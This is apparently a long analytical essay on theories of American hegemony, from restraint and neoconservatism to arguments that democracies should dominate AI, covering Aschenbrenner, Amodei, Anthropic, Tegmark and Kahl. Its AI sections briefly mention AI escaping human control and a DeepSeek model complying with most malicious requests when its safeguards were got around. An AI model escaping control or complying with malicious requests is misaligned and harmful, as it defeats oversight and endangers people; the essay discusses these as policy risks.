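There is no agreed figure for the cost of deep engagement, because the cost depends on what would replace it. Two analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that ending every alliance, bringing all troops home and shrinking the military to match would save about $900 billion over ten years. Few advocates of withdrawal want to go that far, and milder versions might save much less. Moving a soldier from Germany to Texas saves little if the army keeps the soldier, especially since host countries pay many of the costs of American bases.

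The wars are harder to excuse. Brooks and colleagues calculate that Iraq accounted for 67 per cent of American casualties and 64 per cent of the spending in the country's wars after 1990. Afghanistan accounted for most of the rest. They treat Iraq as an outlier and note that many supporters of engagement opposed the invasion. They also expected the war to deter the country from large occupations for a long time, as Vietnam had.

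It seems odd to leave the largest losses out of an assessment of a strategy. If the strategy makes rare disasters more likely, its average losses should include them. The comparison with Vietnam also supports the other side of the argument, since the lesson of that war eventually lost its influence.

### The advocates of restraint

Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the fullest case for a smaller American role. He argued in *A Grand Strategy of Restraint* (2008) and *Pull Back* (2013) that the United States should stop trying to reform the world and instead protect a narrower set of security interests. He estimated that protecting the flow of oil from the Persian Gulf took at least 15 per cent of the American defence budget. The Carnegie Corporation (2015), which has funded his research, quotes his complaint that American strategy "makes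 enemies almost as fast as it slays them".

Posen and others who favour restraint think that American protection leads rich allies to spend less on their own defence, because the United States will make up the difference. Protection may also lead a government to take risks that it would otherwise avoid. They worry most about Taiwan, because a move towards formal independence could start a war between China and the United States.

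Brooks and colleagues reply that free-riding costs the United States little. Economists have found no reliable link between military spending and slower growth, and Japan and the large European economies stopped catching up with the United States in the 1990s even though they spent proportionately less on defence. Allies also contribute in other ways. The United States ranked fourth in spending on the Gulf War of 1990–91 as a share of GDP. Allies also contribute far more than the United States to foreign aid and peacekeeping.

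Brooks and colleagues also question whether "free-riding" is the right word. American protection is not a public good, because Washington can refuse it to any country, and protecting one state may make another less secure. Washington can therefore bargain over it. This is a good answer to Posen, but it weakens the idea that the United States supplies security to the world at large. An ally that could lose its protection has to keep Washington happy. Brooks and colleagues even count the allies' failure to modernise their forces as an advantage, since it keeps the United States militarily dominant.

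The defenders of American primacy have better evidence than their critics on whether reckless allies drag the United States into wars. The political scientist Tongfi Kim found that states usually write alliance treaties to avoid being dragged into an ally's war, and Brooks and colleagues think it nearly impossible to find a clear case of a state being dragged in. The Bush administration publicly opposed moves towards independence by Taiwan's leaders in 2002–03 and 2007–08, while also criticising China's military build-up. Victor Cha, whom Brooks and colleagues also cite, found that the United States designed its early alliances in East Asia to give it as much control as possible over its smaller partners. That control is reassuring about the risk of war, but it suggests that the allies were supervised more than they consented.

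Posen's side has the stronger argument about the temptation to use force. A country with forces all over the world and no serious rival can start wars that a weaker one could not consider. Brooks and colleagues accept that engagement makes the use of force more likely than full withdrawal would. They point out that the temptation would remain if the United States kept a large intervention force at home, as some advocates of restraint propose. But no ally drew the United States into the Iraq war, and neither allied objections nor the United Nations stopped it. That failure is more serious for a theory in which institutions restrain the leading state than for one that claims only that alliances keep the peace.

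### Drezner on the economic return

In *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)* (2013), Daniel Drezner of Tufts University examined three ways that being the strongest military power might make a country richer. Investors might prefer the safest country, the states it protects might offer it money or better terms, and its forces might support a peaceful world economy that benefits everyone, including itself. He found little evidence that military strength attracts private investment. Protected states did seem to make concessions during the Cold War, but less so once the United States had no rival. The evidence was strongest for the wider benefits of peace and openness, though military dominance was only one of their causes.

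Drezner also checked the claim about South Korea against the trade agreement that the European Union negotiated with Seoul at the same time as the United States. The European Union had no soldiers in the country and no security guarantee to offer, so if protection brings better terms, the American agreement should have been clearly more favourable. According to Reason (2013), Drezner found that each side did better in the export sectors it cared about more. The United States may have won its late changes because it had a large market, as the European Union did. The comparison covers only one pair of agreements, but it is a fairer test than asking American officials whether their alliances had helped.

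The political scientists Richard Maass and Carla Norrlof replied to Drezner in *Correspondence* (Maass, Norrlof and Drezner, 2014). In earlier work that Brooks and colleagues rely on, Norrlof argues that military pre-eminence supports the dollar's international role and lets the United States run trade deficits on favourable terms. A response to Drezner summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative also lists foreign investment, bargaining leverage and direct payments from allies as gains.

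Both sides could be partly right, because they do not always measure the same thing. Drezner's results count against paying for ever greater military superiority in the hope of economic gain. They bear less on whether alliances prevent wars, and avoiding one war between major economies would be worth more than any gain from favourable tariffs. Brooks and colleagues call withdrawal a "massive experiment" because nobody can observe the wars that did not happen.

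### An American government that rejects the bargain

Since January 2025 the United States has kept much of its power while its president has attacked the international order built around it. Nye (2025), who had defended American engagement since the 1990s, cited tariff threats against allies, votes with Russia at the United Nations, and withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. He thought it might not be clear until 2029 whether this was a temporary disruption or a lasting decline.

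In 2005 Ikenberry expected the United States to keep coming back to rules because imperial rule would cost too much. In *The end of liberal international order?* (2018), he argued that liberal internationalism was older and broader than American hegemony and would probably survive its current crisis. By February 2026 he thought a collapse had become more likely. In an interview, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), he said the Trump administration was "actively trying to dismantle the system" rather than just stepping back from leadership.

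He still thinks that institutions are hard to dismantle. A president needs an act of Congress to take the United States out of NATO, and middle powers such as Canada, Japan and South Korea have their own reasons to keep international bodies going. But he accepts that a president can undermine NATO without leaving it. Congress cannot make other members believe that American troops would come to their defence.

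In his account of the damage, he also revises his argument about democracy. He describes an "executive order presidency", in which one person can do great harm to the international order without Congress. He adds that polarised countries find it harder to make lasting commitments, because a president who restores the old policy may have only four or eight years before the other party returns to power. Allies can still see what is coming because American politics is open, but this doesn't reassure them when one of the two main parties no longer accepts the bargain.

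Other defenders want to rebuild the American-led order. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, calls on the next president to update and improve it and sell it to the public. The essay attributes much of the order's success to a belief in it shared by every president before Trump. Kagan (2026), in *America vs. the World*, likewise thinks that the order ended because the United States no longer wished to sustain it, and Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, describes what replaced it as predatory. If the order depended so heavily on what presidents believed, its institutions bound the United States less than Ikenberry had hoped.

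Ikenberry therefore proposes legal changes that would restore Congress's role in tariffs and security and make it harder for presidents to govern by executive order. He thinks a new president could credibly offer other democracies a bargain on trade and defence only after these changes. Those countries have already seen American voters return Trump to office once, so they could infer little about later presidents from a friendlier successor's good intentions.

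## The neoconservative case for benevolent global hegemony

Neoconservatives expect less from institutions than Ikenberry does and more from American power and principles. In *Neocon Nation*, the historian Robert Kagan (2008) describes their outlook as an idealist's moralism combined with a realist's belief in the importance of power. In 1996, he and the editor William Kristol named a policy "benevolent global hegemony," building on an argument that the columnist Charles Krauthammer had made as the Cold War ended.

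### Krauthammer's unipolar moment

Krauthammer (1990) argued in *The Unipolar Moment* that only the United States had the means to be decisive in any conflict it chose to enter. His evidence was the Gulf crisis. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States quickly sent forces to protect the rest of the Arabian Peninsula, while Germany and Japan kept out of the way despite their wealth. He thought this had already refuted the many commentators who expected those two countries to become great powers alongside the United States.

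He gave the United Nations almost no credit. He called the coalition against Iraq "pseudo-multilateralism", in which one dominant state acts essentially alone and recruits a few ships and brigades from others to make its action look collective. He thought American leaders did this mainly to please voters at home.

Some conservatives wanted the United States to become a normal country again. Krauthammer replied that Americans had enjoyed a quiet nineteenth century only because the British navy patrolled the oceans and Britain maintained the balance of power in Europe, and that nobody else would do that work now. He wrote that "the alternative to unipolarity is chaos." He worried most about what he called Weapon States, small and aggressive dictatorships with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the missiles to deliver them. The United States, he argued, would have to deny them technology,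 disarm those that got the weapons anyway, and build defences against the rest.

His forecast was only partly right. He named Iraq as the first Weapon State and North Korea and Libya as possible successors, but only North Korea built a nuclear bomb. He also expected unipolarity to be temporary, with other states catching up in perhaps a generation.

### From a moment to an era

In *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy* (1996), Kristol and Kagan argued that the United States was already a hegemon. They urged Republicans to make preserving American dominance over the long term the first aim of foreign policy.

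They began by claiming that peace depends on American power and the will to use it. In the previous six months alone, American carriers had helped deter China from attacking Taiwan, 20,000 American troops had gone to the former Yugoslavia to implement a peace agreement, and American pressure had prevented a coup in Paraguay. They also thought that most major powers preferred American hegemony to the alternatives. Europe and Japan seemed more afraid of the United States leaving than of it dominating them.

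If both claims are true, the lack of a serious enemy is no reason to relax, because potential challengers may be quiet only because American strength deters them. Kristol and Kagan therefore saw American weakness as the main threat to peace, and wanted to preserve American hegemony "as far into the future as possible".

The reasoning about deterrence is plausible but hard to test, because its supporters could cite a dangerous world as evidence that the United States needed more power and a calm one as evidence that its power was working. The reasoning also includes no standard for how much power is enough.

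Kristol and Kagan's claim about other states' preferences depends on which states are counted. Europe and Japan supported American leadership, but the presidents of Russia and China had jointly denounced "hegemonism" that April, which Kristol and Kagan advised Americans to take as a compliment. The political scientist Samuel Huntington disagreed that the world was content with American leadership. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Superpower's Hubris* summarises his 1999 complaint that American officials acted as if nobody challenged their country, boasting of its virtue and lecturing others on its principles.

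### The three imperatives

The first imperative was to spend more on defence. The United States was spending about $260 billion a year, and Kristol and Kagan wanted to add $60 to $80 billion, an increase of 23 to 31 per cent. They argued that the country could afford this because defence would still take less than a quarter of the federal budget, compared with almost half in 1962.

Their figures support only part of the increase. They cite official projections that existing plans were short by $50 to $100 billion over five years, or $10 to $20 billion a year, and say a missile defence system could cost more than $10 billion a year. They attribute much of the rest to new weapons that the military chiefs wanted, but don't say how much those would cost.

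In the late nineteenth century Britain kept its navy as large as the next two combined, whoever owned them. Kristol and Kagan proposed that the United States adopt a two-, three- or four-power standard of its own as a long-term rule, regardless of immediate threats. It already spent more on its military than the next six powers combined, so the rule would have protected its lead from future cuts without requiring a larger one. They hoped that rivals would see competition as futile and give up. Britain's standard did not deter Germany from building a large fleet, and Britain had abandoned it by 1912.

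The second imperative was to involve more citizens in the country's military role. Kristol and Kagan worried that soldiers were maintaining American hegemony for a public that barely noticed. They thought a return to conscription was probably impractical and preferred wider reserve service.

The third was "moral clarity", by which Kristol and Kagan meant that the United States should promote democracy, free markets and liberty abroad, and should sometimes pursue policies aimed at regime change in countries such as Iran, Cuba and China. John Quincy Adams had warned in 1821 against going abroad "in search of monsters to destroy". Kristol and Kagan questioned this warning because the United States was now strong enough to destroy many of them.

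### Whether American interests and morals coincide

Kristol and Kagan wrote that American moral goals and fundamental interests are "almost always in harmony". Their case that American hegemony would be benevolent depends mainly on this premise. If it holds, a government that pursues American interests will usually do good as well.

But the premise concerns American morals and interests, which other countries might not share. Kristol and Kagan would answer that the principles of the Declaration of Independence are universal. Even so, a country can believe in liberty and still object to a foreign state deciding when and how to enforce it.

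Kagan and Kristol's best evidence comes from the Reagan years, when the United States pressed friendly dictatorships in the Philippines and South Korea to change. Both became democracies and remained American allies. Kagan and Kristol acknowledged some counterexamples in their book *Present Dangers* (2000). In *The Present Danger*, an excerpt published in The National Interest, they recall that the United States worked with right-wing dictators against communism, with Stalin against Hitler, and with Mao against the Soviet Union. They call these "tactical deviations" made when American security was under immediate threat. This is a serious concession because it means that morals and interests are most likely to diverge when the stakes are highest.

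One could defend the premise by defining interests more broadly. *Present Dangers* includes honour and greatness in the national interest, as well as security and prosperity. Almost any noble policy then serves the national interest, but the premise offers little reassurance to foreigners, who want to know what the United States will do when acting on its principles would mean losing oil, bases or money.

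If the premise fails even occasionally, the hegemon has to choose between its interests and its principles. Kagan and Kristol offer no rule for this choice, since they reject fixed criteria for intervention and leave the matter to the judgement of statesmen. A president who puts American interests first can harm weaker countries, which have no way to stop it. Putting principle first means asking Americans to pay for wars they may not need, which could exhaust their support for the whole policy. The same difficulty arises for anyone who assumes that American dominance of AI would serve the world because it served the United States.

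### Character instead of institutions

Ikenberry thinks weaker states can accept American leadership because institutions limit what the United States does. Kagan and Kristol accept Wohlforth's point that the United States is too strong for others to balance against easily. They add that other states have less to fear because the United States "infuses its foreign policy with an unusually high degree of ...". For them, the safeguard is the character of the nation and its leaders. They treat international institutions mainly as products of American power, and say that international financial institutions serve American interests.

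Neoconservatives still want allies. *Present Dangers* calls going it alone strategically misguided and "morally bankrupt", and argues that the United States should treat threats to its allies' interests as threats to itself. But allies in this scheme get protection without any formal limit on what the United States can do.

The liberal and neoconservative theories also lead to different policies towards dictatorships. Ikenberry hopes a country like China will find it profitable to join the existing order. Kagan and Kristol think tyrants cannot keep such a bargain, because they lack legitimacy at home and need conflict with an outside enemy to make up for it. They conclude that arms control and trade will not restrain these governments, so a principal aim of American policy should be to replace them, "in Baghdad and Belgrade, in Pyongyang and Beijing".

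They thought sanctions, support for dissidents and help for rebels might be enough against some dictatorships, so they did not propose to invade all of them. But three years before the United States invaded Iraq, they wrote that American troops should have gone on to Baghdad in 1991 and stayed until a friendlier government was firmly established. They cited Germany and Japan as evidence that occupation could work.

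A policy of regime change gives the targeted governments a strong reason to arm. China's leaders might have tolerated American primacy if it threatened only their ambitions in Asia, but they could hardly tolerate a policy designed to end Communist Party rule.

### Objections from conservatives and libertarians

Many of the early critics were on the right. Within months, the conservatives Kim Holmes and John Hillen replied in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing for a position that the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Conservative Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* (1999) calls "more modest, yet assertive".

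The historian Walter McDougall went further in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Some Neo-Cons Are Wrong About U.S. Foreign Policy*, calling benevolent hegemony "a contradiction in terms". He expected an open bid for hegemony to turn rivals into enemies and make allies nervous. He thought Kristol and Kagan had misunderstood Reagan, who promoted democracy to weaken an aggressive enemy and was cautious about using force. By McDougall's count, Reagan sent troops abroad fewer times in eight years than Bill Clinton did in four. McDougall saw a large difference between undermining a hostile dictatorship and making an enemy of a country because it was slow to adopt American values.

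McDougall also defended Adams, who had feared for the United States as well as for its victims. Adams warned that the country might become "the dictatress of the world" and no longer rule its own spirit. The Republican senator Robert Taft, whom Kagan quotes in *Neocon Nation*, had the same worry in the mid-twentieth century. He thought that power over other nations, "however benevolent its purpose, leads inevitably to imperialism".

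After the invasion of Iraq, Kagan replied that neoconservatism was nothing new, since Alexander Hamilton, Theodore Roosevelt, Harry Truman and John F. Kennedy had all believed in American power and an American mission. He makes a good historical case, but it weakens his earlier theory. If militarism, global ambition and "imprudent excesses" also belong to the American tradition, as he says, then the national character is a poor safeguard against them.

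Libertarians objected to the policy's cost and its effect on American government. Reason's *Foreign Policy Folly*, a review of *Present Dangers*, calculated that the policy would cost over $1 trillion every three years, excluding any wars. The book had raised the proposed increase in defence spending to between $60 and $100 billion a year. The reviewer argued that preparing for war leads to higher taxes and a more powerful state, which American conservatives are supposed to oppose. He also argued that free-riding allies and the spread of technology would weaken American dominance anyway. He thought the United States would stay ahead for longer if it spent less on defence and left more money and talent to the private economy.

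### The World America Made

Kagan (2012), in *The World America Made*, defended American power with less talk of virtue. He asked readers to imagine the world since 1945 without it, and credited it with the spread of democracy, rising prosperity and the absence of war between great powers. In a Brookings Institution debate with Ikenberry, *The Future of the International Order* (2012), he said that Americans were no more virtuous than anyone else and that it was laughable to think the United States had consistently obeyed the rules it promoted. In his view, other countries stayed loyal because the United States could protect them.

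Ikenberry replied that democracy and open trade now had supporters worldwide and could outlast American dominance. Kagan pointed to the previous liberal order, which European power had sustained. By his count, there were about 25 democracies at the end of the First World War and 10 on the eve of the Second. This decline shows that democracy can retreat, but the Depression and the aftermath of the First World War also contributed, so it is weak evidence that a single dominant state would have prevented the retreat.

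Christopher Preble pressed this objection in a review for the Cato Institute, arguing that nuclear weapons, trade and changing attitudes to war could also explain the long peace. Kagan admitted that he could not prove American power was decisive. Preble also saw a tension in Kagan's book, which reassured readers that China faced too many obstacles to dominate Asia. He argued that if a distant United States could contain China while policing several other regions, China's neighbours should be able to do much of that themselves, but American protection gave them little reason to try.

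In *Hegemony and After*, Keohane accepted that cooperation needs leadership and that only the United States could then provide it consistently among democracies. But he thought Kagan had dismissed international institutions in about a sentence, by saying that attempts to hand peace and security to a body above the nations had failed. Keohane replied that nobody had tried to put the UN Security Council above the great powers, because each of its five permanent members has a veto. States use such bodies to pursue their own interests, and a leader that works through them can share its burdens.

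### Kagan's view since Trump's return

In his January 2026 essay on the end of the American order, Kagan describes that order as a bargain in which allies bet that the United States would defend them and would not use its strength to exploit them. He thinks Trump has broken both parts of the bargain by imposing tariffs on nearly every ally and threatening the territory of Canada and Denmark. He expects countries such as Germany and Japan to rearm and become independent great powers.

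Kagan can fairly say that he warned for thirty years about what would happen if Americans tired of their role. But *Present Dangers* warned that the United States might neglect the international order through indifference, and Kagan now accuses it of using its power to destroy that order, something a larger defence budget would not have prevented.

Kagan has also changed his explanation of why other states once trusted the United States. In Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Robert Kagan on Trump’s Foreign Policy and the New World Disorder* (2025), he told Kristol, his old co-author, that the United States was restrained overseas because two oceans protected it and it did not need more territory. "It isn't the character of the people," he said, adding that the United States would have behaved differently in Germany's position. He still gives weight to liberal values, which he thinks every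 president from 1945 until Trump shared, but that safeguard depends on whom Americans elect.

By July 2026, in the Brookings Institution's *Will China replace America on the world stage?* (2026), he had concluded that "we blew it" and that anyone expecting American policy to snap back in 2029 was deluded. He wants the United States to help other democracies arm themselves and to stop building an order in which they depend on it. He said the United States could be a "benevolent primus inter pares", or first among equals, instead of a benevolent hegemon, though he was almost embarrassed by how idealistic this sounded.

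## The argument that democracies, led by the United States, should dominate AI

While Kagan was losing hope in American hegemony, people in the AI industry were making a new case for it. Unlike the arguments of Kindleberger, Ikenberry and Kristol, theirs depends on a forecast about technology.

### The argument in five steps

Advocates put the argument in different ways, but most versions contain the same claims:

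1. Very capable AI will give whoever controls it overwhelming military and economic power.
2. Some country or group of countries will have it first and may then be able to stay ahead.
3. If democracies do not get there first, an autocracy probably will, most likely China.
4. Democracies are more likely than autocracies to use this power well and share its benefits.
5. Democracies should therefore gain a large lead in AI and keep it.

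The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. To stop a dictatorship from dominating the world, democracies only have to avoid falling far behind, and a small lead might be enough. Advocates want a large lead because it would leave time to make dangerous systems safe and would let democracies set terms for everyone else. Foreign governments might welcome the extra time for safety but still worry about the terms they would have to accept.

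### Aschenbrenner's "free world"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the starkest early version of this argument in a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to give its owners a lead in technology and other means large enough to dominate the world completely. Other writers call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

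Aschenbrenner took the Gulf War of 1991 as his model. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had much better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner put the technological gap at 20 to 30 years. He reasoned that if AI compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The war is good evidence about battles in open desert but weaker evidence about domination, since the same superiority did not let the United States impose a stable government on Iraq after 2003.

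Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could spend six months checking that it could control its systems and still be ahead, while a country two months ahead could not. He thought a treaty with China "fanciful" because either side could break it in secret and be permanently ahead within months. Once the United States had clearly won, he thought it should offer its adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

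He wrote that he believed in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". This defence is unusual because it doesn't depend on democracies having better values. People who might be wrong need ways to find and correct their mistakes, and a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army could remove those ways permanently. This is a strong argument against permanent dictatorship, but a permanently dominant democracy would pose a similar problem for foreigners, who cannot vote out its government when its mistakes harm them.

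### Amodei's coalition

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more inviting version, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, expand quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Its isolated adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and take the same offer.

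He hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in effect a permanent version of Krauthammer's unipolar moment. He did not think AI would inherently favour democracy, and he worried that it would improve propaganda and surveillance. He thought democracies would have to win first, and might then give people in autocracies information and AI services that their governments could not block.

Amodei was more anxious by January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asked readers to imagine powerful AI as a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thought that if one state's armed forces controlled such a "country" and other states had nothing like it, a war between that state and another would resemble one between humans and mice. He still wanted a democratic coalition to predominate, so that it could contain autocracies and limit their abuses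 of AI.

But he also ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with competitive AI second, ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people, but a government might get around those safeguards with AI tools because they need so few operators. He added that some democracies were already letting these safeguards erode.

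He therefore proposed that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and wanted close oversight of autonomous weapons.

If democracies are the second most serious threat, as Amodei ranked them, nobody can assume that they will use AI well. Their good conduct depends on safeguards that Amodei thought existing law did not fully provide. He compared democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He still supported arming them because he saw no other way to resist autocracies.

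In June 2026, Amodei set out the coalition's terms in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, coordinate their safety rules, help defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. Meanwhile, the coalition would make staying outside less and less attractive.

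### Anthropic's paper and its commercial interest

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the outcome depends partly on the country where companies first build the most capable systems, because that country's political system will shape the rules for using them. It added that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate.

The evidence that Chinese developers take less care than American ones is fairly good. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around a model's safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But this doesn't establish that a larger American lead would make American companies more careful, because they also compete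 with one another and would still do so if every Chinese company fell years behind.

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. It wants tighter limits on Chinese developers' access to chips, action against companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and government help in selling American AI abroad. In its preferred scenario for 2028, a few American laboratories lead the world, and Chinese companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies.

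A company can be right about a policy that makes it money. Amodei has also called for binding regulation of his own industry, and he included AI companies in his list of threats. Still, Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine whether the world would share in the gains. In the scenario Anthropic warns against, China wins customers in poorer countries with cheap models that are good enough for most purposes and can run in local data centres. Anthropic reasonably fears the influence this would give Beijing. But a clinic or small business in one of those countries would gain a cheaper supplier, and could lose it if the American lead grew large enough to drive out Chinese competition.

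### The US government's version

The Trump administration makes a blunter argument in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and promises that winning will bring prosperity and security "for the American people". The plan argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits.

The White House treats other countries mainly as customers and allies. It proposes exporting complete packages of chips, models and software to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this a marked change from the Biden administration, whose January 2025 proposal to limit chip exports had angered allies (CNAS, 2025). The White House still wants allies to copy American export controls. If they sell China what the United States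 withholds, it suggests punishing them with tariffs and extending American controls to foreign-made products.

This is a policy of primacy. Other countries might benefit from it, but the administration does not cite that as a reason for American dominance. Its support for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, might help those countries most.

### What the argument borrows from older theories

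Aschenbrenner's argument is closest to the theory that a dominant state supplies public goods. If American power stopped terrorists from getting AI-designed biological weapons, everyone would be safer, including people in countries that had contributed nothing. Amodei promises excludable goods, which could attract members because countries would receive them only in exchange for political support.

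In other respects Amodei is closer to Ikenberry, since membership is voluntary and states keep their sovereignty. But Ikenberry's leader accepts limits to reassure weaker states, while Amodei's limits mainly protect citizens from their own governments. In June he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons within the United States but defended their use against foreign adversaries. He did not explain what the other members could do if the United States broke the coalition's rules. One day after he published the essay, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

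Anthropic's belief that American political values will carry over into American AI resembles the neoconservative trust in national character. A critic in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and asks why anyone would trust the present American government with such power. Amodei could answer that he listed democracies among the threats himself, but his strategy still depends on them behaving well abroad, which even Kagan no longer takes for granted.

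### Would a democratic lead benefit everyone else?

Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that good values spread automatically from the leading country. Drexel works at the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, and wants the United States to compete hard with China. He points out that American engineers designed the internet to be open and decentralised, but the Chinese government turned it into a powerful tool for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. He also thinks that American AI may already do democracy more harm than good, through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation. He thinks the United States would have to decide what democratic AI should do and then build it.

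Amodei's comparison with Atoms for Peace, the American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, also supports his argument less than it seems to. President Eisenhower announced the programme in 1953, after the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, which Drexel notes had lasted only four years. The offer was good publicity, and it pushed the Soviet Union into building reactors for other countries at great expense. The United States was generous partly because it had a rival. This is only one case, but it suggests that a leader without competitors might share less.

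Advocates also disagree about whether to protect the people with the most to gain, those whose own governments could use AI to repress them. Amodei thinks Chinese citizens are the most likely victims of their government's AI. Aschenbrenner's deal would do nothing for them, because the United States would promise to stay out of China's internal affairs. Amodei also objects to a balance of power, in which several powers have strong AI and none can defeat the others, because autocracies among them could still repress their own people indefinitely. His coalition would therefore try to limit repression inside autocracies. That could do a great deal of good, but it would also give Chinese leaders the same reason to resist that Kristol and Kagan's talk of regime change did.

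The argument therefore gives much stronger reasons to think that Chinese dominance would be bad for the world than that American dominance would be good for it. Further evidence is needed to conclude that other countries would be better off under a commanding American lead than with two or more powers that compete for their business and cannot conquer one another.

### Could anyone control what the winner builds?

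In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, responded to Amodei's first essay. He thinks companies will probably build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people) before anyone knows how to control it. He argues that if Western countries race to build it, China will too, and both will neglect safety. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, everyone loses if either side finishes.

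Amodei agrees that AI could escape human control but denies that this is inevitable, or that theory alone shows it to be probable. He thinks pessimists imagine a system that pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from training. Aschenbrenner sees the danger as a reason to want a bigger lead, since the leader could then slow down without losing it. That works only if the leader does slow down, and a government that has spent years trying to get ahead may not want to.

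Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future is worth 100 to the world if democracies lead, 40 if an autocracy leads and nothing if humanity loses control. A cautious policy carries a 5 per cent risk of losing control and, if that doesn't happen, a 60 per cent chance that democracies lead. Its expected value is about 72. Racing raises that chance to 90 per cent, but it is worthwhile only if the risk of losing control stays below about 23 per cent. For someone who thinks an autocratic future would be worth 70, the limit falls to about 14 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree about racing because one of them fears lasting dictatorship more.

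Racing could also cause a war before anyone wins. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, if Chinese planners believed that the United States was about to succeed, they would have to choose between accepting permanent subordination and attacking American data centres and chip factories.

Tegmark would rather have countries develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular purposes. Each government would set safety standards, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and would forbid general intelligence until developers could quantify the risk and show that it was low enough. He thinks the United States and China would do this out of self-interest and could then force other countries to follow. His alternative therefore also involves a good deal of domination, by two states instead of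 one. It also depends on both governments recognising the danger and trusting each other to hold back, which Aschenbrenner considered unrealistic. Amodei himself has since proposed ways of slowing frontier development.

### One race or several?

Colin Kahl, a Stanford political scientist and former Pentagon official, questions the idea that anyone will win the AI race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the United States and China are competing for the best models, the most computing power, the most foreign users, and the best robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one of these fields does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects American companies to keep the most advanced models while Chinese companies spread cheaper ones and put AI into more machines. Kahl and Mitre had already counted at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race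 is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025).

Anthropic accepts part of this. It also denies that there is a finish line, and names four areas of competition: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and each country's political stability during the economic upheaval. It ranks capability first because better models attract customers and speed up research on chips, weapons and medicine. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

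In January 2026, Kahl thought the best American models were already only marginally better than the best Chinese ones for many everyday uses. American models have apparently pulled further ahead since then, which weakens that part of his case. His point about robots and factories stands unless better models soon allow the United States to overtake China in manufacturing too. Aschenbrenner expected AI to make this possible by automating both research and physical labour, but this is still a forecast.

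If Kahl is right, neither country will gain the overwhelming power on which the argument depends. Falling behind in one field would be less dangerous for the United States, and a lead would be less likely to let it dominate everyone. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, also doubts that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage. He thinks the United States should concentrate on energy, manufacturing and helping people use the technology. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and say the race is not worth running. If so, other countries would have more reason to care about who supplies useful AI at a reasonable price than about who has the best model.

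### The countries outside the coalition

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, accepts Amodei's account of the dangers but thinks a coalition is too small to manage them. A disease designed with AI would spread to members and non-members alike. Inspectors would need access to the places where the risks were greatest, many of which could lie outside the coalition. Governments are also more likely to obey rules they helped write.

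Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, objects in particular to how the plan treats developing countries. He says Amodei's essay mentions them only once, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might choose to distribute. Yet many have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, so they are among the countries most exposed to the risks. He would involve them in setting standards from the start, begin work on verification through the UN General Assembly, and give a body broader than any coalition the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

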